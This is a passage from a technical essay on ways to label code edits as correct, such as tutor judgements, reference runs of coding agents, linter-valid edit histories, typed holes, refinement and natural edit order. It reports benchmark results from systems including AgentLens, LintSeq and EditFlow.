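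Some tutors accepted a hint in the second stage and later rated it invalid, or the other way round. Adding more tutors would show which hints most people accept, but some edits may have no stable answer about whether they are valid. The original hints from the first stage also scored only about 0.8 on both datasets, so roughly a fifth of the hints an expert suggested did not get a second vote.

Simple distance rules did badly by this standard. One system, which finds the closest correct solution and suggests edits based on missing or extra pieces of code, scored 0.04 on iSnap and 0.07 on Python. SourceCheck, which also uses the closest solution but can match code that has moved, scored 0.38 and 0.40. ITAP, which gives one carefully chosen hint per request, had the best Python score, 0.51, though it had the advantage of being able to use unit tests and Python-specific features.

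Deletions account for part of the problem. They made up about 18% of the systems' hints, but only 17 of the more than 600 deletions matched an accepted hint. Many would have removed unnecessary but harmless code. A distance rule treats any code that isn't in the target as an error, while the tutors usually left such code alone.

The systems also performed poorly on unusual programs. One student began a guessing game by asking whether the player wanted to play, and put the rest of the code inside a condition that required the answer "yes". None of the six systems produced a valid hint for this program.

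The tutors' standards partly reflect students' needs. The tutors marked 13% of the invalid hints as "Too Soon". For example, a hint about where to use a variable may confuse a student who has initialised it incorrectly, though the suggested edit could still be a correct step towards the finished program. Someone training a program-writing model might accept that edit, so these sets can't be reused as training labels without changes.

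### Whether language models support another approach

Human judgements are expensive, so a labeller may want to ask a language model which edits are acceptable. This works only if the model can accept a valid approach that it would not have chosen itself. *MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) tested a similar ability in language models acting as programming tutors.

The evaluation used 150 interview-style problems, each with a brute-force solution, a more efficient one and an optimal one. A simulated student proposed one of the three, and a language model judged whether the tutor's reply supported that approach or guided the student towards another. General advice that suited any solution counted as support. If the tutor had already suggested an approach, the student always proposed a different one.

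The four tutors, all open-weight models, supported a soundly reasoned approach in only 34% to 47% of conversations when they opened with their own advice, and in 46% to 59% when they first asked what the student was thinking. In one conversation, the student planned to compare each number in a list with all the later ones, which works but is slow. Llama 3.3 called this a good start, then steered the student towards storing the numbers for quick lookup.

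Llama had evidently identified the slow method as workable, so redirecting a student is different from calling their approach incorrect. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about how a model would label edits. The instructions required the tutors to ask leading questions but did not require them to follow the student's approach. A labeller's instructions could include that requirement.

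Training helped somewhat. Cen and Sonkar fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B on conversations in which the tutor supports the student's approach and introduces a better one only after the student has finished. Among conversations that began with a question, support rose from 50.7% to 60.6% for students with sound reasoning, and from 41.9% to 59.6% for students with flawed reasoning. Another version, which was also given a list of the three valid solutions in training and in use, reached 56.8% for sound reasoning and 61.9% for flawed reasoning, so adding the list brought no consistent improvement.

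The list did help the model suggest a better solution once the student had finished. The score for soundly reasoned approaches rose from 0.570 to 0.936, on a scale from −1 (the tutor always moves to a less efficient solution) to 1 (it always moves to a more efficient one). A labeller who gives a model a list of valid programs should therefore check whether the model uses the list to accept different approaches or only to find the best one.

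### Building the set from successful runs

Labellers can also collect solutions that have already worked. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) reviews this method in teaching. Student solutions can be a better source of hints than one expert solution, but a comprehensive set of expert solutions generally works best. Even simple programming exercises have so many possible solutions that past attempts cover only a small fraction of them.

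AgentLens applies the idea to coding agents. Sahoo and colleagues collected 2,614 runs in which the agent OpenHands, using eight different language models, tried to resolve 60 real software issues. They kept the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs. This left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed their tests and 679 failed.

For each task, AgentLens merges passing runs into a prefix tree. Runs share a path while their actions match and branch where they differ, so each complete path is one known way to solve the task. Two actions can match without being identical, for example if they edit the same function or make similar searches. The tree used to score a run never includes that run.

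Most of these actions are not edits. Fixed rules assign each one to a stage: exploration, implementation, verification, or orchestration, which covers planning and bookkeeping. The rules agreed with 93.8% of the labels on which human and model annotators had reached a consensus. AgentLens then combines four signals into its main score:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | Whether the run contains the tree's actions in roughly the same order | 20% |
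| Set coverage | How many of the tree's actions occur in the run, in any order | 15% |
| Coherence | Whether the run moves forward through the stages, with penalties for going back and for blind retries | 30% |
| Temporal profile | Whether the mix of stages early, midway and late in the run resembles the tree's | 35% |

The score has an AUROC of 0.766 for predicting success, which means that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one about 77% of the time. Comparing each run with its single most similar passing run gave a higher AUROC of 0.805, so merging the runs did not improve the prediction, although the tree can show where a run leaves the known paths.

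Sahoo and colleagues use a second score to decide which passing runs are "Lucky". Of its 100 points, 65 depend on similarity to the reference runs, 25 depend on coherence, and 10 go to every run that passes. Runs below 47 are Lucky and runs at 70 or above are "Ideal". The score classed 122 passing runs (10.7%) as Lucky, 785 as "Solid" and 229 as Ideal. The cut-off of 47 is hard to justify because it comes from a pilot study of the main score, not this one.

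The weights put new solutions at a disadvantage. Suppose a passing run shares no actions with the tree but goes through the same stages in the same order, without a backward step. It can get at most 65 points, so it cannot be Ideal, however good its code is.

Sahoo and colleagues found that 42 of the Lucky runs succeeded through repeated attempts, 41 made partial fixes that the tests did not catch, 19 were short and never checked the result, and 5 explored excessively. They classed the other 15 as "Divergent-but-Valid", and without these the Lucky share is 9.4%. In one of the 15, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug, fixed it and checked the fix. The run scored 37, mainly because it overlapped with only 11.3% of the reference.

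One task, which produced 16 of the 122 Lucky runs, also raises doubts about the test results. In one of those runs, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but did not edit the source code, and the run still counted as a pass. The tests can pass without a fix, or the log is missing a step, but either way the agent did not reach a correct program by lucky edits.

A reference built from past successful runs leaves out valid routes that none of those runs took. Suppose five runs each follow one of the eight valid orders for `fetch`, chosen at random. Any given order has a (7/8)⁵ ≈ 51% chance of being absent from the tree, which contains about 3.9 of the eight orders on average. For a commit with eight independent hunks, five runs cover at most five of the 40,320 orders. Similarly, about 53% of the passing runs in the AgentLens data were orderly but had little structural overlap with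 the tree.

Merging runs by program state would recover some of the missing orders. If one developer follows DABC and another follows ADCB, a prefix tree accepts only those two orders. But both developers pass through the state in which only A and D are in place. Merging the runs at that state also gives the valid orders DACB and ADBC. Merging can't recover a design that no run has tried.

The choice of reference runs also affects the results. In a check on one task, this choice accounted for 64.1% of the variation in how well the score separated passes from failures, and the order of merging accounted for the rest. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt all the trees without runs from the model being scored, the Lucky share fell from 10.7% to 8.3%.

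Coherence and temporal profile make up 65% of the main score's weight, so a run's score depends mostly on whether it goes through the stages in a familiar order and at familiar times. Many developers fix a bug by running the failing test, reading the code, making the change and running the test again. AgentLens counts the move from the first test to reading as a step backwards, so this run gets a coherence of 2/3 instead of the 1 it would get without the first test. The score therefore reintroduces a preferred order, but for stages instead of edits.

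That preference has some basis in data, since Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot set of 278. Runs with a familiar order may well succeed more often. This can help someone decide which runs to inspect, but a step that comes at an unusual time isn't necessarily wrong.

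## Requiring every intermediate program to be valid

A labeller can also count an edit as correct if the resulting program is well formed. Any order of edits is then acceptable as long as the program is well formed after each one. For `fetch`, this rules out making edit B first, even though edit A can fix the program later.

The main advantage is that the labeller doesn't need to know the target. Reference orders, distances and sets of successful runs all require at least one finished program to compare with, while a checker needs only the code before and after the edit. The checker also applies the same test to every design, whether `fetch` sets the time limit on a shared connection or takes it as a parameter. A failed check also identifies the edit that caused it, so in the order B, A, C, D, only B is marked wrong.

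"Well formed" can mean several things. The table lists three standards, from the most lenient to the strictest.

| Standard | An edit is correct if | What this guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| No new linter errors | an automatic checker finds no errors that were not there before | as far as the checker can tell, the code parses and uses only names that exist |
| Well typed, with holes | all the written parts have consistent types, and explicit holes stand for the missing parts | the parts fit together, so no function receives text where it needs a number |
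| Faithful to a specification | the new program provably meets every requirement that the old one met | if the first program met the specification, so does the last |

### Building valid histories with a linter

A linter scans code for defects without running it. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus generated their synthetic edit sequences with LintSeq, an algorithm that uses the Python linter pylint. In LintSeq, a program state contains some of the finished file's lines in their original order. They call a state "linter-error-free" if the linter reports exactly the same errors for it as for the finished file, so errors already in the finished file don't count against it.

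The algorithm works backwards from the finished file:

1. Delete one line at random.
2. Run the linter on the rest. If there are new errors, delete the lines they affect and check again, until no new errors remain. Save the result as a state.
3. Repeat until the file is empty.
4. Reverse the list of states and compute the diff between each state and the next.

Here is a short program to try it on:

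```python
import math                  # 1
r = float(input())           # 2
area = math.pi * r * r       # 3
print("Area:", area)         # 4
print("Done")                # 5
```

Suppose the algorithm first deletes line 2. It must also delete line 3, which now uses an undefined `r`, and then line 4, because `area` is undefined. Lines 1 and 5 remain. (Pylint treats the unused import as a warning, not an error.) If the algorithm next deletes line 5 and then line 1, the reversed history has three edits. The first adds the import, the second adds the closing message, and the third adds the three lines between them.

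If LintSeq instead deletes lines 4, 3, 1, 2 and 5 in that order, no deletion causes an error and the history has five one-line edits. LintSeq can produce 32 different histories for this program, ten of which add one line at a time. The three-edit history has a probability of 1/10 and the five-edit one 1/120, so the sampling favours larger edits. LintSeq also never puts unrelated lines, such as 1 and 5, into the same edit, even though the program would also be valid after such an edit.

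LintSeq's edits are all insertions, so it could not have produced the edits to `fetch`, where A, B, C and D each replace a line. A labeller can still apply the same check to them. Pylint reports an error if B or C comes before A, so the check gives the same eight valid orders as running the program.

A linter misses some errors, though, especially in languages such as Python that do little checking before a program runs. If edit B passed `timeout` and `url` to `download` in the wrong order, pylint would probably report nothing.

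### What models learned from valid edits

Piterbarg and colleagues pooled two public datasets into 88,900 pairs of an instruction and a Python program, and sampled five edit sequences for each program. The programs average 14 lines, and the sequences average about four edits. They then trained six models, with 150 million to 14 billion parameters, to write programs edit by edit. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models on the original whole programs for the same number of steps.

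They had built the two smallest models themselves, which let them keep the test problems out of the training data. The table gives the percentage of problems these models solved on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises with tests. When a model gets ten attempts at a problem, the problem counts as solved if any attempt passes the tests.

| Model and training data | HumanEval, 1 attempt | HumanEval, 10 attempts | MBPP, 1 attempt | MBPP, 10 attempts |
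|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M, whole programs | 9.1 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 21.6 |
| 150M, LintSeq edits | 12.8 | 20.6 | 13.6 | 24.4 |
| 400M, whole programs | 11.3 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 22.2 |
| 400M, LintSeq edits | 13.4 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 29.9 |

These 2024 results are for very small models, and current models do far better, so only the differences between the rows are still of interest. The edit models do best in every column. With one attempt, each gain is only about as large as its statistical uncertainty, but most of the gains with ten attempts are much clearer.

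The larger models show the same pattern more strongly. With one attempt at each HumanEval problem, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) solved 38.4% after training on whole programs and 38.5% after training on edits. With 50 attempts, it solved 64.2% after training on whole programs and 82.7% after training on edits. Training on edits seems to have made the model's programs more varied without making a typical one much better. That is plausible, since the edit models were trained on five versions of each program and the whole-program models on only one.

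To test whether the linter mattered, Piterbarg and colleagues made a second dataset by deleting a random number of random lines at each step. It was the same size as the first and had almost the same number of edits per program (3.9 against 3.8). They sampled from the small models at a high temperature, which makes the output more varied but less reliable, so the scores are lower than in the table. Without the linter, the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt fell from 6.4% to 4.5% for the 150M model and from 8.4% to 6.0% for the 400M model. On MBPP it fell by about a quarter or slightly more. With 50 attempts, the 150M models solved almost the same share of MBPP problems, 35.1% with the linter and 34.4% without.

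This is the best evidence that valid steps make better training data than arbitrary ones. But removing the linter both produced broken intermediate programs and scattered related lines across different edits. A fairer test would keep related lines together but insert them in an invalid order, for example by adding a call before the function it needs.

Another result suggests that validity is not the whole explanation. On HumanEval, the LintSeq models' finished programs passed the tests more often than those of the models trained on whole programs, but they also contained linter errors more often. The LintSeq models had trained only on valid steps, but nothing forced them to take valid steps when they wrote code.

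Piterbarg and colleagues also varied the number of sequences per program and found that five worked better than one or ten. They trained every model for the same number of steps, so a model with ten sequences per program trained on each one less often, which may explain why the extra variety didn't help.

Later work has extended the method and found limits to writing code by editing. *D3* (Piterbarg, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 850,000 Python files written by people, producing 8 billion tokens of training data, and used a language model to add a rationale to each sample. Training Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters on this data before their usual fine-tuning raised the share of problems they solved at the first attempt by 3 to 6 percentage points on tests of writing and fixing code. The models were particularly good at completing programs that a person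 had started.

Andrejev (2026), in *Diffs vs. Whole Files*, got the opposite result on changes to existing apps in the Dart language. When models with 100 million and 500 million parameters rewrote the whole file, 80.2% and 90.0% of their outputs, respectively, passed an automatic code check. When they made a series of edits, only 34.7% and 50.1% did, despite about ten times as much training data. Much of the damage came from edits whose search text matched several places in the file, because the software then changed the first match. Making edits was competitive with rewriting the whole file only for short, local changes.

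The two results are compatible, because Andrejev's training edits did not have to leave the code valid. One published example adds a `main` function that creates a `SimpleTextWidget` when nothing in the file defines it yet. The experiment shows that writing code as edits isn't better in itself, but it doesn't compare valid edits with invalid ones.

*AutoIndexer* (2026) does not require intermediate programs to be valid. It creates drafts by applying random edits in reverse to a finished text, inserting randomly chosen tokens wherever a later edit will delete something. The model learns to turn these drafts back into the original. Its training therefore includes deletions, unlike LintSeq's, but the drafts can be nonsense.

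### Typed programs with holes

A type system assigns each part of a program a type, such as number or text, and rejects combinations that don't fit. Ordinary type checkers are designed for complete programs, so they can check little of a program that someone is still writing. A hole solves this by standing for a missing part.

Omar, Voysey and colleagues (2016), in *Hazelnut*, built a small formal language around this idea. Hazelnut is a structure editor, which means that the user changes the program's syntax tree directly instead of typing text. Suppose `incr` is a function that adds 1 to a number, and the user wants to write `incr(incr(3))`. Written with ⟨ ⟩ for a hole, the steps are:

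```text
incr(⟨ ⟩)            the argument is missing
incr(⟨incr⟩)         a function stands where a number belongs
incr(⟨incr(3)⟩)      the contents of the hole are now a number
incr(incr(3))        the user removes the hole
```

Without the hole, the second line would be a type error, since `incr` needs a number and gets a function. Hazelnut puts the misplaced function inside a hole and postpones the check. A stricter editor could require the user to create the inner call before naming the function in it. That order is valid, but it forces people to write from the outside in. Omar and colleagues added holes with contents specifically to avoid imposing it.

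They proved two theorems, and a computer checked the proofs. The first, called sensibility, concerns single edits. Leaving out the position of the cursor, it says:

if Γ ⊢ e ⇒ τ and an action turns e into e′, then Γ ⊢ e′ ⇒ τ′ for some type τ′

Here Γ lists the available variables with their types, and e ⇒ τ means that the expression e has type τ. In words, every action the editor allows on a well-typed program leaves a well-typed program. Where the surrounding code expects a particular type, the new expression must still fit it. The other theorem, constructability, is that some sequence of actions builds any well-typed expression from an empty hole. An editor that requires valid states can therefore still produce every valid program, although it may rule out a convenient sequence of edits. Text editors don't guarantee that each edit leaves a valid program. *Toward Semantic Foundations for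 Program Editors* (2017) notes that low-level text edits may break properties that structured edits preserve.

Sensibility makes correctness labels uninformative, because if every possible edit leaves a valid program, every edit is correct. Eric Zhao, Maroof and colleagues (2024), in *Total Type Error Localization and Recovery with Holes*, went further and showed how to mark the errors in any program of their language so that the errors act as holes. Their editor, Hazel, has no meaningless states. Making edit B first would then produce a valid program with a mark on the unknown name `timeout`, and all 24 orders would pass.

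A labeller could avoid this by accepting empty holes but not marked errors. Edit B would still fail if it came first, but a developer who wanted to start in the body could write `download(url, ⟨ ⟩)`, make edit A, and then fill the hole with `timeout`.

Models that write code from left to right need a slightly different test, because their unfinished programs usually stop in the middle of an expression. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the text so far can still become a well-typed program, and blocks any token after which it can't. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` takes text. The method rejects the continuation `, 10)`, which is grammatical but gives a type error, and accepts `.toString()`, which turns the number into text. This is again a test of reachability,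 but of a well-typed program rather than a correct one. It is informative here because the model can't delete what it has written.

### Refining a specification

Types rule out parts that don't fit together, but a well-typed program can still do the wrong thing. The strictest standard requires each step to preserve what the program is supposed to do. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, traces stepwise refinement, in which each step breaks a problem into smaller ones, to Wirth's 1971 work. The refinement calculus, which the survey credits to Back, turned this into a set of mathematical rules.

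The usual definition, as in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (2024), uses weakest preconditions. For a program S and a desired result P, wp(S, P) is the weakest condition on the starting state that guarantees that S will finish with P true. A program S₁ refines S₀, written S₀ ⊑ S₁, if it succeeds wherever S₀ did:

S₀ ⊑ S₁ if and only if wp(S₀, P) ⇒ wp(S₁, P) for every P

*Refinement orders for quantum programs* (Feng and Zhou, 2025) describes the method as a chain of programs S₁, …, Sₙ. If S₁ satisfies the specification and each later program refines the one before it, then Sₙ also satisfies the specification, because refinement is transitive.

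A small example starts from a specification and ends in code:

```text
S1:  set r to the larger of a and b

S2:  if a >= b:  set r to the larger of a and b
     else:       set r to the larger of a and b

S3:  if a >= b:  r = a
     else:       set r to the larger of a and b

S4:  if a >= b:  r = a
     else:       r = b
```

The step from S2 to S3 is correct because wp(r = a, "r is the larger of a and b") is the condition a ≥ b, and the program reaches that line only when a ≥ b. If the line were `r = b` instead, the condition would be b ≥ a, which may be false at that point. A linter and a type checker would accept either version.

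The two branches can come in either order. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (2026) explains that refining a small piece of a program is sound wherever the piece sits, because the operations that combine pieces are monotonic. Compilers, for example, turn a matrix multiplication into smaller loops, then into operations on several numbers at once, and finally into machine instructions. If each stage is a refinement, the final code satisfies the original specification.

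The drawback is that someone has to write the specification and prove each step. Tools can help, and the same 2026 paper describes a code generator in which a language model works within established refinement laws. But *Programming Language Features for Refinement* (2016) notes that mainstream languages have no way to record the steps. The paper describes adding such features to Dafny, a language with built-in verification, and reports that making them usable was difficult.

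Refinement also works better for writing new programs than for handling changed requirements. Suppose the old version of `fetch` has to wait for a page however long it takes. Edits A, B and D respect this, because old calls still have no time limit. Edit C makes one call give up after five seconds, so it is not a refinement of the old program, even though it is the purpose of the change. The developer would have to change the specification first and justify the edits against the new one.

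### When good changes break the code for a while

Developers often break a program while improving it. Many write a call before the function exists, because the call shows them which arguments the function will need. Omar and colleagues cite 1,460 hours of logs from the editor Eclipse in which 44.2% of the recorded states were not even grammatical, and others contained type errors. Many of these were probably half-typed lines, which larger edits would skip over, but larger edits would still leave some intermediate programs invalid.

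*Pantograph* (Prinz, Blanchette and Lampropoulos, 2024) gives the example of a function that applies `not` to every element of a list. Generalising it so that callers can supply any function in place of `not` takes five insertions: a new argument in the type signature, the matching parameter in the definition, an extra argument in each of two calls, and a use of the new parameter. Any one of these alone leaves a type error, so a labeller who checks types after each insertion would mark the first one as wrong, whichever it was.

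They solve this by changing what counts as one edit. In their editor, Pantograph, the programmer adds the parameter and the editor automatically updates the signature and both calls, leaving holes for the new arguments, so the program stays well typed throughout. LintSeq also bundles related lines, and Jiang and colleagues' storage example needed bundling too. But a label on a bundle doesn't identify which part is wrong. If the entire change becomes one edit, there are no intermediate programs to check.

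Placeholders keep the edits small. A developer who wants to write the call first can add an empty function with the right name and arguments, then fill in the body later. Stepwise refinement allows this order too. According to *A Refinement Calculus for Logic Programs*, intermediate programs may contain pieces of specification and so may not be executable. Although refinement is the strictest of the three standards, it is more permissive than a linter here because a specification can stand in for code that doesn't exist yet.

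LintSeq has no placeholders, and in its histories a function is never added after a call to it, so a model trained on them gets no practice at writing the call first. If linter-based labels were then used to train a process reward model, it would learn to treat this common way of working as a mistake. A labeller could instead tolerate errors that disappear within a few edits. How long developers tolerate broken code, and whether temporarily failing tests should be penalized, are separate questions.

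### When valid edits achieve nothing

An edit can pass all these checks without contributing anything. Adding a function that is never called causes no errors, and neither does deleting the whole file. LintSeq's backward phase consists entirely of deletions that leave valid code. The linter and the type checker only check the program at each step, not whether an edit moves it forward or backward. If a program is valid before and after an edit, undoing the edit is valid too, so rewarding every valid edit would allow the same endless loop as the more tolerant distance rule.

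Refinement doesn't fully solve this. Every program refines itself, and two programs that always behave alike refine each other. S1 and S4 in the example above have the same effect, so replacing the finished code with the original specification counts as a correct step.

The objection matters less for training data. Every LintSeq edit adds lines that the finished program keeps, so no edit is wasted if that program is good. The objection matters more when a labeller judges edits that a model proposes, since there is no finished program to judge them against. Validity can then serve as a condition that every edit must meet, but a separate measure has to decide how much the edit helps, because a linter treats the documentation in edit D the same as an irrelevant comment.

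Mündler and colleagues tested a method of enforcing validity during generation on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, with models of 2 to 34 billion parameters. Without the method, type errors caused 94% of compilation failures. When models wrote new programs or translated existing ones, the method cut compilation errors by more than half, but the number of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms. The gain was much larger, 37% on average, when the task was to repair code that did not compile.

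## Following the order that developers find natural

A developer who calls a function before writing it temporarily breaks the program, but the next step is obvious. On this view, an edit is correct if a developer who had made the earlier edits would naturally think of it next. Temporary errors don't matter, and neither does the order that a particular developer followed.

The case for this standard is that out-of-order suggestions distract developers. Suppose a developer has just added `timeout` to the definition of `fetch` and is about to use it in the body. If a tool then suggests a change in a distant file, the developer has to stop and work out what the change is for, even if the project will need it later. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption during bug fixes, and 30 to 60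 minutes during architecture and security work. It also cites a study in which delaying suggestions raised the share that developers accepted from 4.9% to 18.6%. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a field study of 15 professional developers, participants took 45.4 seconds to interpret well-timed suggestions and 101.4 seconds to interpret suggestions they had requested. These results concern when a suggestion appears, and don't show which of several useful edits should come first.

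GitHub's experience with training data gives some more direct support. It first trained its next-edit model on pull requests, which are finished changes submitted for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model. The first version to outperform the ordinary model was trained on recordings of volunteers' editing sessions. Pull requests don't record the order of edits, but they also lack abandoned edits and examples where the right choice is to suggest nothing, so order may explain only part of the improvement.

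### Four relations between edits

EditFlow, the system that Liu and colleagues built around this idea, starts from labels on pairs of hunks. Each pair gets one of four relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x ≺ y | x suggests y | x cuts a block of code and y pastes it elsewhere |
| x ≻ y | y suggests x | the same two edits, listed the other way round |
| x ∼ y | either suggests the other | x removes a parameter from a function and y removes the argument from its calls |
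| x ⊥ y | unconnected | x and y fix unrelated problems |

The relations describe how a developer reasons, not what the program needs in order to run. Defining a new function and adding a call to it have the relation ∼, although adding the call first causes an error.

The labels form a graph with an arrow from each edit to every edit it suggests. If H is the set of edits already made, the natural next edits are

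Succ(H) = { y not in H : an arrow leads to y from some x in H }

Liu and colleagues call these relations a partial order, but they differ from the partial orders described earlier. Arrows can run both ways, and the relation isn't transitive, so x need not suggest z even if x suggests y and y suggests z. Liu and colleagues drop transitivity because a developer who skips y may not see why z is necessary.

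In the `fetch` example, adding the parameter (A) plausibly suggests using it in the body (B), passing it in a call (C) and documenting it (D), and each of these suggests A. B, C and D don't directly suggest one another. A developer can start with A and continue in any order, or start with B, C or D and make A next. That gives 12 natural orders. These are the eight that keep the program running, plus BACD, BADC, CABD and CADB. If suggestion were transitive, every edit would suggest every other, and all 24 orders would be natural.

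The main example in the EditFlow paper is the eight-hunk commit with 40,320 possible orders, which changes four files of the terminal program kitty. The developer first adds an argument, `for_keep_focus`, to one function call. The called function's signature and body then need to change, which leads to changes in other functions along two branches. Seven hunks remain after the first edit, but only the changes to the signature and body follow naturally from it.

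When Liu and colleagues replayed the commit, the coding assistant Claude Code skipped both and suggested a hunk further down one of the branches. They then made the signature and body edits and asked another assistant, Cursor, what to do next. Cursor suggested a suitable hunk but also proposed undoing the body edit. To count such cases, they sort suggestions into four classes:

- **Keep:** a remaining edit from the commit that some earlier edit suggests.
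- **Jump:** a remaining edit from the commit that no earlier edit suggests.
- **Revert:** a suggestion to undo an edit already made.
- **Break:** an edit that is not in the commit.

A suggestion can be classed as a Break without being a mistake. If the recorded commit gives `fetch` a `timeout` parameter, a suggestion to set the time limit on a shared connection object instead is a Break, even if it would work equally well. The classes allow edits to be made in different orders, but they still assume one finished program, divided into one set of hunks.

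### Recovering an order that nobody recorded

A log shows the order one developer followed but not the other orders that would have felt natural. Two of the paper's authors therefore labelled 100 commits from 45 popular Python projects by hand, working independently and then settling their disagreements by discussion. The commits contain 772 hunks, and the labels produced 1,747 arrows. The work took 77 person-hours. The paper mentions agreement checks but gives no agreement rate, which would have shown how far two people agree on what is natural. Disagreement among the programming tutors suggests that the rate matters.

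Liu and colleagues then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, learn to predict the labels by writing instructions for itself, without retraining. It wrote them from batches of labelled examples, examined where they succeeded and failed, and revised them over five rounds. With the best instructions it labelled 87.26% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 53.39% for DSPy, an established prompt-optimisation tool, and 53.27% for instructions the annotators had written.

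Those comparisons may be too easy to beat. The dataset has 2,901 labelled pairs and 1,747 arrows. If nearly all the links ran both ways, as they do in the kitty commit, the arrows would connect only about 30% of the pairs, and a method that labelled every pair "unconnected" would be right about 70% of the time. If all the links ran one way, it would be right about 40% of the time. The tuned instructions beat either figure, but perhaps by much less than 34 points.

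The labels may also reflect the structure of the code more than how developers think. The annotators could see which hunks depended on each other, and the model's input lists the code elements that connect a pair. Part of what feels natural to a developer is probably just going from one use of a name to the next. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits* (2026) describes TRACE, a system that finds some next edits with ordinary programming tools, such as those that rename a variable everywhere, and finds the others with a neural model. In a simulation, its acceptance rate was 6.15% higher than Cursor's.

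A second test used 500 commits, with 3,059 hunks, from a large technology company that had recorded the order of its employees' edits. Liu and colleagues counted contradictions instead of measuring accuracy. Suppose a recording of `fetch` has the order ABCD, and the model predicts that A suggests C. The prediction could still be right even though C doesn't come straight after A in the recording, because ACBD would have been just as natural. A prediction that C has to come before A, however, would contradict the recording. The tuned instructions led to 30 contradictions, the annotators' own instructions to 121, and two simpler prompts to 195 and 203.

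Counting violations is fairer than requiring a match with one recorded order, but it favors methods that avoid committing to an order. A method that answered "either" for every pair would presumably have no violations, because any recording fits that answer. The authors acknowledge that a single recording leaves some false predictions undetected. They also treat every violation as a definite error, which seems too strict, since they note elsewhere that developers sometimes edit in a counter-intuitive order out of habit.

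### How much of the gain comes from order

Part of the motivation for EditFlow was a trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools. Liu and colleagues name broken concentration as a key factor in the slowdown. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, later reported that developers who returned for another study were about 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. This is weak evidence because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, but METR thinks a speedup is likely. The trials didn't isolate the effect of edit order, so we can infer little about it from the slowdown.

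To measure order more directly, Liu and colleagues simulated a developer who works through a real commit and asks an assistant for suggestions after each edit. If any suggestion is a Keep, the developer makes one of those edits. Otherwise the developer picks another natural next edit. On 50 hand-labelled commits, an average of 68.81% of suggestions from Cursor and Claude Code disrupted the developer's flow by this measure. Of all suggestions, 8.83% were Jumps, meaning right edits at the wrong time, and about 53% were Breaks. Making every right edit at the right time would therefore have fixed roughly one in eight disruptive suggestions.

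EditFlow filters the suggestions of an existing assistant. The language model judges how each suggestion relates to the developer's last edit. EditFlow shows the suggestion if the last edit leads naturally to it, or if either could lead naturally to the other, and holds back the rest for possible use later. The table gives the results on 500 further commits, as percentages of all suggestions before and after filtering. CoEdPilot is a smaller research system.

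| Assistant | Keep | Jump | Revert | Break | Keep + Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 24.0 → 38.5 | 9.0 → 3.9 | 6.8 → 6.5 | 60.2 → 51.1 | 33.0 → 42.4 |
| Claude Code | 30.8 → 46.9 | 9.8 → 3.6 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 53.5 → 45.5 | 40.5 → 50.5 |
| CoEdPilot | 13.3 → 33.2 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 2.3 → 1.9 | 82.9 → 62.6 | 14.8 → 35.5 |

The last column is ordinary precision, the share of suggestions that belong to the rest of the commit, regardless of timing. Fewer Jumps can't raise it, so we can use it to separate the two effects. Cursor's Keep share rose by 14.5 points, of which 9.4 came from higher precision and 5.1 from fewer Jumps. For Claude Code the split was 9.9 and 6.2 points, and CoEdPilot's whole gain came from precision. Even this split overstates the effect of timing, since removing only the Jumps from Cursor's suggestions, and all of them, would have raised its Keep share only from 24.0%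 to 26.4%.

On this benchmark, the same tuned instructions filtered the suggestions and produced the graph used to grade them. Results on 25 hand-labelled commits avoid this circularity and are more favourable to the order hypothesis, with fewer Jumps accounting for about half of the Keep gain for Cursor and Claude Code.

Using the relation labels to remove a Break is still useful, since an edit with no connection to the last one is often irrelevant to the whole change. But that makes EditFlow largely a relevance check. Liu and colleagues don't report a comparison with an equally strict filter that checks only whether an edit belongs to the change, which would be needed to isolate the value of order.

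Commercial tools give a rough idea of what a filter can do without a model of edit order. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training Cursor's suggestion model on developers' decisions to accept or reject its edits. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If a developer will accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing an edit is

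0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. GitHub had a similar result in its November release, with 24.5% fewer suggestions shown and a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. EditFlow's improvement in Cursor's precision, from 33.0% to 42.4%, is also about 28% in relative terms, although precision in a simulation and acceptance by live users are different measures.

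Whether a developer accepts a suggested edit is arguably a better test of naturalness than whether the edit matches a recorded order, because a developer who was about to make edit C may happily accept edit B. Acceptance also depends on the developer. GitHub found that some developers wanted fewer suggestions, while others wanted them constantly.

### What the user study adds

Liu and colleagues also tested EditFlow on 32 computer science students, in four groups of eight. Each group used either Claude Code or CoEdPilot, with or without the filter, to make three changes taken from real projects. The students received the first edit of each change and had to continue until its tests passed. The table gives average times in minutes, with an asterisk where the filter made a statistically significant difference.

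| Task | Claude Code | Claude Code with EditFlow | CoEdPilot | CoEdPilot with EditFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a new argument through a chain of calls | 7.5 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 7.0* |
| Make the kitty change | 12.4 | 8.0* | 13.1 | 6.6* |
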